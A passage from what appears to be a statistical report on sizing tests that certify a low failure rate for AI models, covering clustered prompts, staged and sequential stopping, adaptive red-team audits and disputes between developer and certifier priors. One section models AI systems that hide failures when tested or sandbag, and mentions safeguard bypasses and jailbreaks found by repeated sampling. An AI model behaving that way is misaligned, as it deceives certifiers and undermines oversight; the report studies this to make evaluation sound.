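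Average power can hide the risk of low power, so it helps to report the whole distribution. In the running example, the plan (298, 0) has an average power of 77% and a median of 81%, but there is a 10% chance that the true failure rate gives the developer less than a 50% chance of passing. With (627, 2), that risk is 1.4%.

A developer can also use this distribution to set its target, for example by requiring a 90% chance that power is at least 80%. The chance is 53% for the plan (298, 0), 83% for (472, 1) and 91% for (627, 2), so the developer would run 627 trials. Under this rule, unlike with an average, near-certain success at very low failure rates can't make up for a poor chance of success at higher ones. Kunzmann and colleagues call this the quantile approach and admit that there is no obvious way to choose the required chance, here 90%.

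The choice of rule can matter enormously, as their example of a survival trial shows. The prior is a normal distribution for the benefit, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at −0.3 and 0.7. The smallest benefit that matters is 0.05. Four rules, all built around 80% power, give these sample sizes:

| Rule | Patients |
|---|---|
| 80% power at the smallest benefit that matters | 3,140 |
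| 90% chance of at least 80% power, if the benefit matters | 834 |
| 80% average power, if the benefit matters | 218 |
| 50% chance of at least 80% power, if the benefit matters | 120 |

No trial of any size could have an 80% chance of correctly finding a benefit that matters, because the prior probability of such a benefit is only 78%. The paper prints 86%, but that figure doesn't follow from the stated prior and would make the 80% target attainable. The trial with 218 patients has about a one-in-five risk that its power is below 50%, although it looks like a reasonable compromise.

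None of these rules says why the target should be 80% or 90%. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) recalls an objection by the statistician Dennis Lindley to rules that fix the precision of an estimate in advance: they don't weigh what the sample is worth against what it costs. A fixed assurance target has the same weakness. Kunzmann and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size that maximises

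λ × P(correct pass) − n

where λ is the value of a correct pass divided by the cost of one trial. Their plan with 218 patients is the best choice if success is worth 1,732 times the cost of a patient, or about $52 million at $30,000 each. A sponsor that can't put a value on success can work backwards like this and ask whether the implied value is plausible.

In the running example, increasing the number of trials from 472 to 627 raises assurance by 4.6 percentage points. The extra 155 trials are worth running if a pass is worth more than about 3,400 trials. Increasing the number again to 772 is worthwhile only if a pass is worth more than about 6,800 trials. Suppose a trial costs $20 and certification is worth $1 million to the developer, so that λ is 50,000. The best plan is then 1,311 trials with up to seven failures allowed, which has an assurance of 98.9%. If the developer stopped at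 the conventional 90% target instead, it would save about $14,000 on testing but be five times as likely to fail the evaluation.

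## Allowing for related trials and unrepresentative prompts

The plan of 627 trials with up to two failures assumes that every trial is a separate draw from the situations the certifier cares about. Real tests often don't meet this assumption. Evaluators may sample several responses to each prompt or write many prompts from one template, so the trials partly repeat one another. The prompts may also differ from what users and attackers send after release. Adding trials can make up for repetition but not for prompts that don't resemble deployment.

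### The design effect

Intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are among trials that share a prompt, template or attack family. If ρ is 0, a failure on a prompt gives no extra reason to expect another failure on it. If ρ is 1, the responses to a prompt either all fail or all succeed.

Suppose evaluators sample m responses to each prompt. Each outcome has a variance of θ(1 − θ) and a correlation of ρ with the m − 1 others, so the number of failures on the prompt has a variance of

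m × θ(1 − θ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate of θ. With ten responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the running example needs about 1,190 responses to match 627 independent trials.

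Sharing a template has the same effect on prompts. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the required number of trials rises from 627 to about 2,130.

Extra responses to the same prompt soon add little information. By this measure, a prompt never counts as more than 1/ρ independent trials, or ten if ρ is 0.1, so the developer needs at least 63 prompts however many responses it samples for each. The developer could avoid this problem by sampling one response to each of 627 unrelated prompts. Repeated sampling makes sense mainly when good prompts are scarce or when the goal is to measure ρ.

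### Giving each prompt its own failure rate

The design effect corrects the variance of the failure count, but the pass rule depends on the probability of very low counts. Kaur therefore calls it a first-order heuristic. The full model gives each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from

Beta(θ(1 − ρ)/ρ, (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)/ρ)

This distribution has a mean of θ, and two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The number of failures on a prompt then follows the beta-binomial distribution, which we also used to calculate the assurance of a test plan. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) applies the beta-binomial to repeated attacks on a model.

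If the mean failure rate θ is 1% and the correlation ρ between responses to the same prompt is 0.1, the prompts' failure rates follow Beta(0.09, 8.91), and 93.2% of prompts give ten clean responses out of ten. If responses were independent, 90.4% would. Clustering therefore makes clean results more likely and weaker as evidence. The design effect implies 94.8%, which overstates how much clustering weakens the evidence.

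This table shows how many prompts the certifier in the running example needs, with ten responses to each and no failures:

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Prompts needed, by design effect | Prompts needed, by beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 57 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 164 | 102 |
| 1 | 10 | 298 | 298 |

When a test finds failures, the certifier can count the prompts with at least one failure instead of the failing responses. If ρ is known and failures are rare, a second failure on the same prompt adds almost no information about θ. With a ρ of 0.1, the certifier can allow two failing prompts out of 91. That plan takes 910 responses instead of 1,190, and its assurance is 94.2%, almost the same as the original plan's.

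The saving depends partly on the assumed beta distribution of failure rates across prompts. At a failure rate of 1%, ten clean responses to a prompt are worth 7.0 independent trials under the beta model. If 9% of prompts failed 11% of the time and the rest never did, ρ would still be 0.1, but the ten responses would be worth 6.5 trials. If one prompt in a thousand always failed and the rest failed 0.9% of the time, the ten responses would be worth 9.1. The design effect gives 5.3 in every case, so a developer that uses it to size a clean test will run too many trials.

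Both halves of the assurance calculation have to use the new model. To predict the results, the developer draws θ from its design prior, then a failure rate for each prompt, then the responses. The certifier's analysis has to use the same structure. Suppose the certifier instead treats ten responses to each of 63 prompts as 630 independent trials and allows two failures. With a ρ of 0.1, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 12% of the time instead of 5%. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass 93% of the time instead of 97%, because one weak prompt can produce three failures by itself.

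### Where the correlation comes from

The parties rarely know ρ, so they should give it a prior as well. Any estimate of ρ has to come from earlier tests in which something failed, because a clean test has no failures to check for clustering. If anything, a clean test makes a high ρ more credible, since clean tests are more common when trials are related.

The coding prompt-injection results used earlier to build a design prior contain such data. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 45 of 8,000 attempts, spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. A beta-binomial model fits both figures with a ρ of about 0.03, so the 8,000 attempts are equivalent to about 1,300 independent trials. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 562 times across 23 scenarios, which implies a ρ of about 0.27 and makes its 8,000 attempts equivalent to only about 145 independent trials. A developer that carried ρ over from one model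 to the next could therefore misjudge the effective number of trials by a factor of nine. If later attempts built on earlier ones, the estimates of 1,300 and 145 are both too high.

Repeated sampling is another way to see clustering. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models about 90 risky prompts. A conventional test took three responses per prompt, and a deeper one took up to 100. In the deeper test, with output randomness set to its minimum, Gemma 3N still gave harmful responses 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%.

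For every model, the deeper test left fewer prompts without a failure, as expected when each prompt has many more chances to fail. This doesn't mean the shorter test underestimated the failure rate per response. Broadwater treats the responses as independent and warns that the resulting uncertainty estimates may be optimistic. If ρ were 0.1, the 9,000 responses per model would give only as much information about behaviour on new prompts as about 830 independent trials.

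If the question concerns only the prompts in the test, sampling more responses keeps improving the estimate. Longjohn and colleagues took this approach when they tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it refused 98 of them. After 50 randomly sampled responses to each request, the most probable number of requests that the model would refuse more than 95% of the time was 94. This result describes those 100 requests well, but a certifier who wants to know about other requests still has a sample of only 100.

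*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting failure rates for several numbers of attempts per prompt, because a model that refuses a request once may comply if it is repeated. These rates would also help to estimate ρ. If 1% of single responses fail and responses are independent, 9.6% of prompts will fail at least once in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. With a ρ of 0.1, the figures are 6.8% and 21%. The paper does not settle whether the extra failures found by repeated sampling are real, since the judge may wrongly count some incoherent responses as failures. A certifier should have people check a few of them before using the rates to estimate ρ.

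### Prompt rates and response rates

If a developer doesn't report how harmful responses cluster by prompt, readers can't calculate the exact rate of harmful responses. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts were flagged and each prompt had five responses. Depending on how many of the five responses to each flagged prompt were harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the responses, so the total can't be exactly 4 or 20.

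The certifier in the running example would need to know where in that range the truth lies, because the published figures are compatible with both an easy pass and a clear fail. If the 1,640 responses were independent and four of them failed, the posterior probability of a failure rate of at most 1% would be 99.97%. If responses to the same prompt always all passed or all failed, there would in effect be 328 trials with four failures, and the probability would be 23.5%.

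Some 2026 disclosures are better. The Opus 5 coding results include a unit, the number of attempts and the number of broken scenarios, which is enough for a rough estimate of ρ. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another AI model checked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. It names the session as the unit, but readers would also need to know how many different scenarios the sessions covered. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model bypassed safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use, but the summary gives no counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one measure with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to judge clustering.

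Kaur recommends that developers report the failure count and sample size in the same unit, along with the number of responses per prompt and either ρ or an upper limit on it. They should also give two confidence intervals, an exact one that ignores clustering and one from a model that accounts for it. Putting the effective sample size into the exact formula isn't a substitute, because that formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

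### Doubting independence altogether

A certifier may not know whether the trials are related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, treat this doubt as another prior belief. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability λ that one failure is followed directly by another. If λ equals the failure rate, the trials are independent, and if λ is higher, failures come in bursts. The certifier states how probable it is that the trials are positively correlated, and the method finds the worst-case prior consistent with that probability.

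Confidence at first rises with each clean test, much as it would if the tests were known to be independent, but then it peaks and falls towards zero. This happens whenever the assessor gives any nonzero probability to positive correlation between tests. A belief in negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes no noticeable difference.

The cause is the extreme case in which λ is 1 and the system either always passes or always fails. A system with a 2% failure rate would then have a 98% chance of passing a test of any length. Ten thousand trials without a failure are no stronger evidence against this case than ten are, but they are evidence against every system with a small failure rate and independent trials.

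Allowing for correlation has an odd effect in the running example, where more clean trials can eventually lower confidence. A conservative assessor who was 90% confident of a failure rate of at most 0.1% needed 83 clean trials when certain that the tests were independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a 1% probability, the requirement rises to 100. Confidence peaks at 98.1% after about 440 clean trials and drops below 95% after 1,565, so the assessor would certify the system after 1,000 clean trials but not after 2,000.

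That reversal happens partly because the assessor has stated so little. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, and a system with that rate would complete 1,565 trials without a failure only about one time in five. If the assessor had good reason to think the rate was probably far below 0.1%, and said so, the fall would come much later.

It never comes if the system might be perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that confidence then keeps rising, but only to a cap. If w is the prior probability of a perfect system and φ the prior probability of positive correlation, the cap is

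w / [w + (1 − θ0)φ]

With a w of 70%, a φ of 5% and a threshold of 1%, the cap is 93.4%, so no clean test could meet the 95% requirement. The assessor would have to reduce φ to 3.7%. This result is of little use for language models, because it is so hard to defend the claim that their failure rate is exactly zero.

If the prior rules out a failure rate of exactly zero, a very small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. The same paper considers 100,000 tests without a failure, on a system whose developers were aiming for a failure rate of one in 100,000. If the tests are assumed to be independent, the conservative 99% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 21,000. With a prior probability of only 0.35% that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten.

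Paradoxically, a few failures can help, because a mix of passes and failures rules out a system that always does the same thing. After a failure, enough further successes can raise confidence towards certainty, though the number needed may be very large. However, if the failures are isolated and the assessor gives positive correlation between trials at least as much prior probability as meeting the reliability goal, the worst-case confidence stays at zero.

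This model links each test to the one before, so it suits a control system that carries its state forward better than a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh. But Salako and Zhao give two reasons why a run without failures can mislead, and both apply to chatbots too. The tests may be too easy, or the judge that checks the answers may miss failures. A certifier can investigate both directly, for example by running the prompts on a model known to misbehave and giving the judge known failures to grade. That evidence would reduce φ more than additional clean trials would.

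### From the test to deployment

Even independent trials measure the failure rate only on the kind of prompts the protocol draws. Kaur shows with an example that this rate puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model fails on only one type of request. If that type almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all deployment traffic, the model will pass the test and fail almost constantly in use. Ruling this out requires a linking assumption, which is a stated belief about how the two rates are related.

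Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described the prompts behind its internal red-team evaluation as a "large representative set", but a certifier would want to know what the set was representative of. To see how closely public benchmarks resemble real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so similar results on both wouldn't show that either represents deployment.

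These measurements are of little use for estimating the rate that matters most, because the real queries came from ordinary use and requests for harmful help should look different. A benchmark could be unlike everyday traffic but similar to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar failure rates, since a small rewording can turn a refused request into a successful jailbreak.

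The system around the model can also change. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than it did without those instructions. A test without them would overstate the failure rate on claude.ai, but it might be accurate for a customer whose product omits them.

### Giving the link its own prior

The certifier can put the linking assumption into its analysis as a parameter. In the simplest version, the deployment failure rate is k times the test failure rate, and the certifier states a prior for k. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the two rates are equal and a 20% chance that the deployment rate is five times higher. After n clean trials under the uniform prior, the probability that the deployment rate is above 1% is

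0.8 × 0.99^(n + 1) + 0.2 × 0.998^(n + 1)

The second term uses 0.998 because a deployment rate of 1% would then mean a test rate of 0.2%. It takes 699 clean trials to bring the total down to 5%, compared with 298 if the two rates are known to be equal. The test contains no information about k, so only data from deployment, or from something very like it, can change the 80% and 20%.

More trials help here because k has an upper limit. If there is a 6% chance that the prompts miss a type of request on which the model fails often enough to exceed the threshold, the certifier's confidence can't exceed 94%, so it can't meet a 95% requirement.

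A model that behaves differently under test causes more trouble, because clean results make that explanation more probable. Let s be the prior probability that the system meets the threshold in deployment, and h the prior probability that it breaks the threshold but never fails in a test. A clean test is certain in the second case and at most certain in the first, so the results can't improve the odds of s to h. The certifier's confidence after any clean test is therefore at most

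s / (s + h)

To reach 95%, h must be no more than a nineteenth of s. A certifier that starts 90% confident in the system can tolerate an h of up to 4.7%, while one that starts at the uniform prior's 1% can tolerate only about one in 1,900. The uniform prior's pessimism made little difference to the developer when every bad system was likely to fail the test, but it matters a great deal once some bad systems could pass.

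The cap is a best case. Suppose the board member whose Beta(1, 99) prior led to a requirement of 200 clean trials now assigns 2% probability to the model hiding its failures from testers, and keeps the old prior for the other 98%. Confidence rises to 90.7% after about 300 clean trials and then declines, so the system can't pass with a clean record. It could pass with exactly one failure in 374 trials, because the failure would rule out a model that never fails in a test. No certifier could use that rule in practice, since a developer could arrange a failure. A more realistic version would let a model that hides its failures occasionally fail in tests, which would make a single failure less reassuring.

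Choosing h for a current model is hard. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). But the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Calibrating the test on a model known to misbehave helps less than usual here. As Kaur points out, if the target recognises tests and the reference model doesn't, the calibration overstates the evidence that a clean result provides.

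Adding different tests won't necessarily help either. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, ten tests that it detects may provide little more information than one. To reduce h, the certifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model failing to detect a test, such as from studying its internal workings or monitoring its behaviour in real use.

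## Testing in stages and stopping early

A developer that plans 627 trials may not need all of them. Its design prior gives a 77% chance that none of the first 298 will fail, and 298 trials without a failure are enough to satisfy the certifier in the running example. The parties could agree to check the results after 298 trials and pass the system if none has failed. Otherwise they would continue to 627 trials and pass the system if it had at most two failures in total.

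### Assurance with an interim look

The assurance of a staged test is the probability of passing at any of its looks, averaged over the design prior. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for drug trials and estimates it by simulating whole trials, including their stopping rules. In the running example, it can be calculated exactly. If exactly one of the first 298 trials fails, the developer's Beta(1, 999) prior becomes Beta(2, 1296), which gives an 89.4% chance of at most one more failure in the remaining 329.

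| Failures in the first 298 trials | Probability | Chance of then passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 17.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 50.7% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an assurance of 94.9%, compared with 94.3% for the single-stage plan (627, 2). The staged plan's assurance is slightly higher because a system that passes after 298 trials can't be failed by later results. The test continues past that point 23% of the time, so the expected size is 298 + 0.23 × 329, or about 374 trials, 40% fewer than 627.

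The developer can also stop at the third failure, since the system can no longer pass. This doesn't reduce assurance, but it lowers the expected number of trials only from 374 to 362, because the design prior makes three failures unlikely. The rule saves many more trials if the prior is wrong. A system with a failure rate of 2% would reach its third failure after about 150 trials on average, whereas without the rule the test would nearly always run all 627.

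Some developers will want to stop when a pass is unlikely but still possible. Salsbury and colleagues base this decision on the predictive probability, the chance of eventually succeeding given the results so far. This probability depends heavily on the prior. After two failures in 298 trials, the developer's design prior gives a 50.7% chance of passing, while the certifier's uniform prior gives 10.7%. As in planning, the developer can use its own prior, although two early failures are a reason to doubt it. The certifier has no reason to object to either choice, because giving up early can only lower the chance of a false pass, as Zhou and Ji (2021) point out in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*.

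### The dispute over stopping rules

Passing early is more controversial. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing the plan (298, 0), and the same chance of passing (627, 2). Under the two-stage plan, it has a 5.0% chance of passing at 298 trials and a further 3.2% chance of passing at 627, for a total of 8.2%. Adding a look at 472 trials, where the certifier allows one failure, raises the total to 9.4%.

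More looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. In a drug-trial example from Zhou and Ji, the chance of approving a drug with no effect rises from 5% with one look to 17% with ten and 39% with a thousand. It approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

Many Bayesians reply that this is the wrong worry. After 298 clean trials, the certifier's posterior is Beta(1, 299) whether the parties had planned to stop there or to go on to 627. According to *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018), the principle that conclusions shouldn't depend on the stopping rule probably goes back to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Jimmie Savage, an early Bayesian, who was scandalized by the idea when he heard it from Barnard in 1952 but later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

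A developer also cannot count on reaching 95% by testing longer. If the certifier's probability that the system meets the threshold is 94%, the next trial may raise or lower it, but under the certifier's own beliefs its expected value after that trial is still 94%.

Zhou and Ji prove a stronger guarantee. If the failure rates of the systems tested are distributed like the analysis prior, at most 5% of passes under a 95% pass rule are false, however often the certifier looks at the data. For the two-stage plan and the uniform prior, 4.4% of passes are false.

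The guarantee depends on the prior being accurate. Suppose half of all submitted systems fail 0.1% of the time and the other half just over 1%. Then 4.9% of passes would be false under the single-stage plan (627, 2) and 7.8% under the two-stage plan. Zhou and Ji found the same weakness in simulations. The share of false approvals stayed at about 5% or below when the analysis prior matched the real spread of drug effects. When the prior was a hundred times wider than that spread, the share rose from 0.9% with one look to 22.5% with a thousand.

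De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that people can fully ignore the stopping rule only if their prior describes beliefs they would bet on. Few certifiers could say that a uniform prior does this. If the analysis prior is a convention, the certifier needs some other protection against repeated looks at the data. It is reasonable to limit the chance that a system at the threshold passes.

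Even a strict Bayesian may care about the testing plan when deciding what to do next. Zhou and Ji describe two investigators with the same prior, costs and results from 200 patients. The first can look again at 300 patients and should continue, while the second has no further look before the maximum of 400 and should stop and declare the drug effective. The extra look makes continuing worth more to the first investigator.

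### What a certifier can require

In its draft guidance, the FDA asks drug companies to specify the success criterion for every look in advance. If the criteria are meant to limit false positives, the company can set them so that the limit applies to all the looks together. One COVID-19 vaccine trial did this, as Zhou and Ji note. It used a Bayesian analysis with four planned interim looks and boundaries that kept the overall chance of a false positive at 2.5%.

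An AI certifier could do the same by requiring a higher posterior probability. Every plan in this table allows no failures at the first look and up to two at the last. The expected sizes don't include the reduction from stopping at the third failure.

| Posterior probability required | Trials at first and last look | Assurance | Expected trials | Chance of passing if θ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
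| 95%, one look only | 627 | 94.3% | 627 | 5.0% |
| 95% at both looks | 298, 627 | 94.9% | 374 | 8.2% |
| 97.1% at both looks | 352, 700 | 93.7% | 443 | 4.9% |
| 99%, then 95.3% | 458, 635 | 94.2% | 514 | 5.0% |
| 95% at both looks, sceptical prior | 437, 738 | 92.7% | 529 | 2.9% |

Requiring 97.1% at both looks keeps most of the saving. The expected size is 443 trials, 184 fewer than with a single look, and assurance drops by only 0.6 percentage points. Using a stricter threshold at the first look than at the last preserves more assurance but saves fewer trials. Zhou and Ji found the same trade-off among the standard designs for drug trials.

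The last row uses the sceptical Beta(2, 34.9) prior from earlier, with the pass rule unchanged. The FDA suggests sceptical priors as an alternative to stricter criteria, because they make it harder to stop the test after a lucky start. In this case the prior is stricter than it needs to be, so the developer has to run extra trials. The FDA also warns that results depend more on the analysis prior at an early look, when there are few data to outweigh it.

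### The sequential probability ratio test

A certifier can also check the results after every trial. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. It compares two specific failure rates, for example a good rate of 0.1% and a bad rate of 1%. After y failures in n trials, the ratio of the two probabilities of those results is

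(0.1%/1%)^y × (99.9%/99%)^(n − y)

Each clean trial raises the ratio by about 0.9% and each failure divides it by ten. The system passes if the ratio climbs to an upper boundary and fails if it drops to a lower one. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, gives the standard boundaries, which in this case are

(1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α)

where α is the permitted chance of passing the bad system and β the permitted chance of failing the good one. If both are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. A system then passes after 326 clean trials, or after 581 with one failure, and it fails if two of the first 185 trials fail.

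A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 415 trials on average, a third fewer than the plan (627, 2), which has almost the same error rates. In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test gives the same guarantees as a fixed one with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the dangerous capability is absent. In an example from *AgentAssay*, checking whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80% takes about 109 trials with a fixed plan, but an average of 52 with the sequential test if the rate hasn't changed.

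No other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at the two chosen failure rates. But the number of trials has no fixed maximum, so the developer still needs to budget for a long test.

This method supports a pass decision directly, and a small change makes it safe to stop at any time for any reason. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays there, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. For higher failure rates the chance is lower. A certifier that passes systems only at a ratio of 20 can therefore check the results as often as it likes, which statisticians call anytime validity. The developer needs somewhat more trials, 332 without a failure instead of 298. It needs 587 with one failure and 842 with two. If testing is capped at 842 trials, assurance is 92.7% and the expected number of trials is about 426.

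### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software, which Pilditch designed and described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), instead stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. By default, this means that a 97% credible interval (a range with a 97% posterior probability of containing the true rate) is less than five percentage points wide. The software can also stop when the interval is barely narrowing any more.

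Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. In each setting, he ran about 200 test items ten times each, then worked out where optstop would have stopped. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the roughly 2,000 trials, or 59% to 84% when the score was either right or wrong. Stopping early would have changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

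Those savings don't carry over to certifying a low failure rate. With a uniform prior in place of optstop's more elaborate model, 68 clean trials are enough to make the interval narrower than five points, but the probability that the failure rate is at most 1% is then only 50%. Optstop has a safeguard for rare events, which multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. With the safeguard on, 348 clean trials are needed, and the probability rises to 97%. The nine settings did not test the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

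A precise estimate can also leave the certifier undecided. After 18 failures in 2,000 trials, the interval is less than one percentage point wide, but the probability that the system meets the threshold is only about 62%. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Optstop is therefore better suited to measuring a failure rate than to deciding whether a system passes.

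The sequential method of Longjohn and colleagues also estimates rates. It uses the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next, so it needs fewer responses to reduce uncertainty about a fixed set of prompts. A certifier can't apply the (n, c) rule to the combined failure count, because the method samples some prompts more often than the protocol would.

### When the auditor chooses the next case

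Red-teamers usually test where they expect failures, so their failure count doesn't estimate an average rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) offer a way to draw conclusions from such a search in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a required level. The auditor can change the group it is testing after every result.

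The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the group it has chosen is a failure mode. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate in every group and the auditor bets that the chosen group fails 10% of the time. Each failure multiplies the stake by ten, and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.91. If the system has no failure mode, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever it stops. Two failures in 18 trials are enough to reach 20 and reject the system.

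In tests on science questions, with a weakness planted in chemistry, an auditor given information about where to look needed only 15 to 25 observations. The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories still learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

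Passing a system takes longer than failing one. The parties set a budget of m observations for finding a failure mode, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out. An auditor that has found nothing so far might still find a failure with the next approach it tries.

A pass also means only that this auditor, using this strategy, did not settle on a failure mode. To conclude that there are none, the certifier has to assume that the auditor would eventually have found any that existed. In the experiments, audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a planted weakness. The method therefore strongly supports a decision to fail a system, but how well it supports a pass depends on the auditor's skill. It doesn't estimate θ, so a certifier whose threshold applies to the average failure rate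 still needs a separate test with randomly drawn trials.

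## When developer and certifier honestly disagree

In the running example, the developer is 99.996% sure its system meets the threshold, while the certifier's uniform prior gives this only a 1% chance. Suppose both parties state what they really believe and have seen the same test records. They could still disagree, for instance about how much a chatbot's predecessors reveal about it. Singpurwalla (2020), in *"Adversarial Stress Testing" of Lifetime Distributions*, gives aircraft and software certification as examples where the manufacturer and the regulator may honestly disagree about the probabilities, yet each needs the other to reach a good outcome.

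### The case for two priors

The certifier's posterior is proportional to

P(results | θ) × analysis prior

Once the parties have fixed n and the pass rule, the verdict depends only on the test results, not on the developer's design prior. An overconfident developer mainly risks its own money. If it expects a failure rate of 0.05%, it might choose the plan (298, 0), which has an assurance of 87% under the prior Beta(1, 1999). But if the true rate is 0.3%, the developer has a 59% chance of failing the test.

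This argument takes n as given, but the certifier has some interest in how the developer chooses it. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing under either plan, (298, 0) or (627, 2). At a failure rate of 2%, the chance is 0.24% under the first plan and 0.03% under the second. Under its uniform prior, the certifier expects 5.0% of passes to be false with the smaller plan and 2.2% with the larger. If that difference matters to the certifier, it can set a minimum number of trials without asking about the developer's design prior.

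Sharing a vague prior also makes planning impossible. Pan and Banerjee found a limit of about 50% for normally distributed data, which arises because a very vague prior spreads its probability evenly over an infinite line and the threshold cuts that line in half. In the running example the limit is 1%, because only 1% of the uniform prior lies on the favourable side of the threshold.

### The case for one prior

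A person should use the same prior to forecast a test and to judge its results. The assurance is then the probability they give to a pass, and the 95% in the pass rule is their own confidence in a system that passes. With two priors, neither party believes both figures. In the running example, the certifier would think the 94.3% assurance far too high, and the developer would think the pass rule far too demanding.

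Muirhead and Şoaita (2013), in *On an Approach to Bayesian Sample Sizing in Clinical Trials*, use a single prior but don't argue against using two. They mention the two-prior approach, call it straightforward to implement and leave it aside. They defend making the whole calculation Bayesian, instead of averaging the power of a conventional significance test. Wilson and Farrow nevertheless cite the paper as an argument for a single prior.

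Their main example, a drug for restless legs syndrome, shows what can go wrong when a company uses one prior and has to convince a regulator. Patients' symptoms are scored from 0 to 40, and the company expects the drug to improve the score by 4 points more than a placebo. The trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug works is at least 97.5%. With a vague prior, whose standard deviation is 8 points, a trial of 60 patients has a 50% chance of success. When Muirhead and Şoaita use a prior that carries as much information as 30 earlier patients in each group, the chance rises to 78%.

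Much of the 78% chance of success comes from using the company's optimism again in the analysis. Under the sharper prior, the drug already has a 97.4% chance of working before the first patient enrols, just short of the 97.5% required for success, so an observed improvement of 1.7 points would be enough. If the regulator analysed the same trial with a flat prior, the drug would need an improvement of 4.0 points, and the company's chance of success would be 49%. The 78% figure is right if the company is deciding for itself whether the drug works, but would badly mislead it if it has to persuade a regulator with a flat prior.

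The parties could also negotiate a joint prior. *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) proposes a method for this, called "let the data decide", and finds that it saves the manufacturer a lot of work compared with using the regulator's prior alone. The tests still classified factories well when the factories were much worse than expected, provided both parties' priors were realistic.

A simple joint prior for the running example is a mixture of the developer's Beta(1, 999) and the certifier's uniform prior. With equal weights, the system would pass after 16 clean trials instead of 298. Even if the developer's prior had a weight of only 5%, 113 would be enough. Clean trials are more probable under the developer's prior, so they quickly shift the weight towards it, and a certifier that agrees to equal weights has conceded nearly everything. That might be reasonable if the certifier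 really thinks the developer has an even chance of being right, but it is a mistake if the certifier only wants to be diplomatic.

### The certifier's own forecast

The certifier can also use its analysis prior to forecast the test. If a pass requires a posterior probability of at least 95%, then at least 95% of the passes it expects must be correct. The probability of a correct pass can't be greater than the probability that the system is good enough, so

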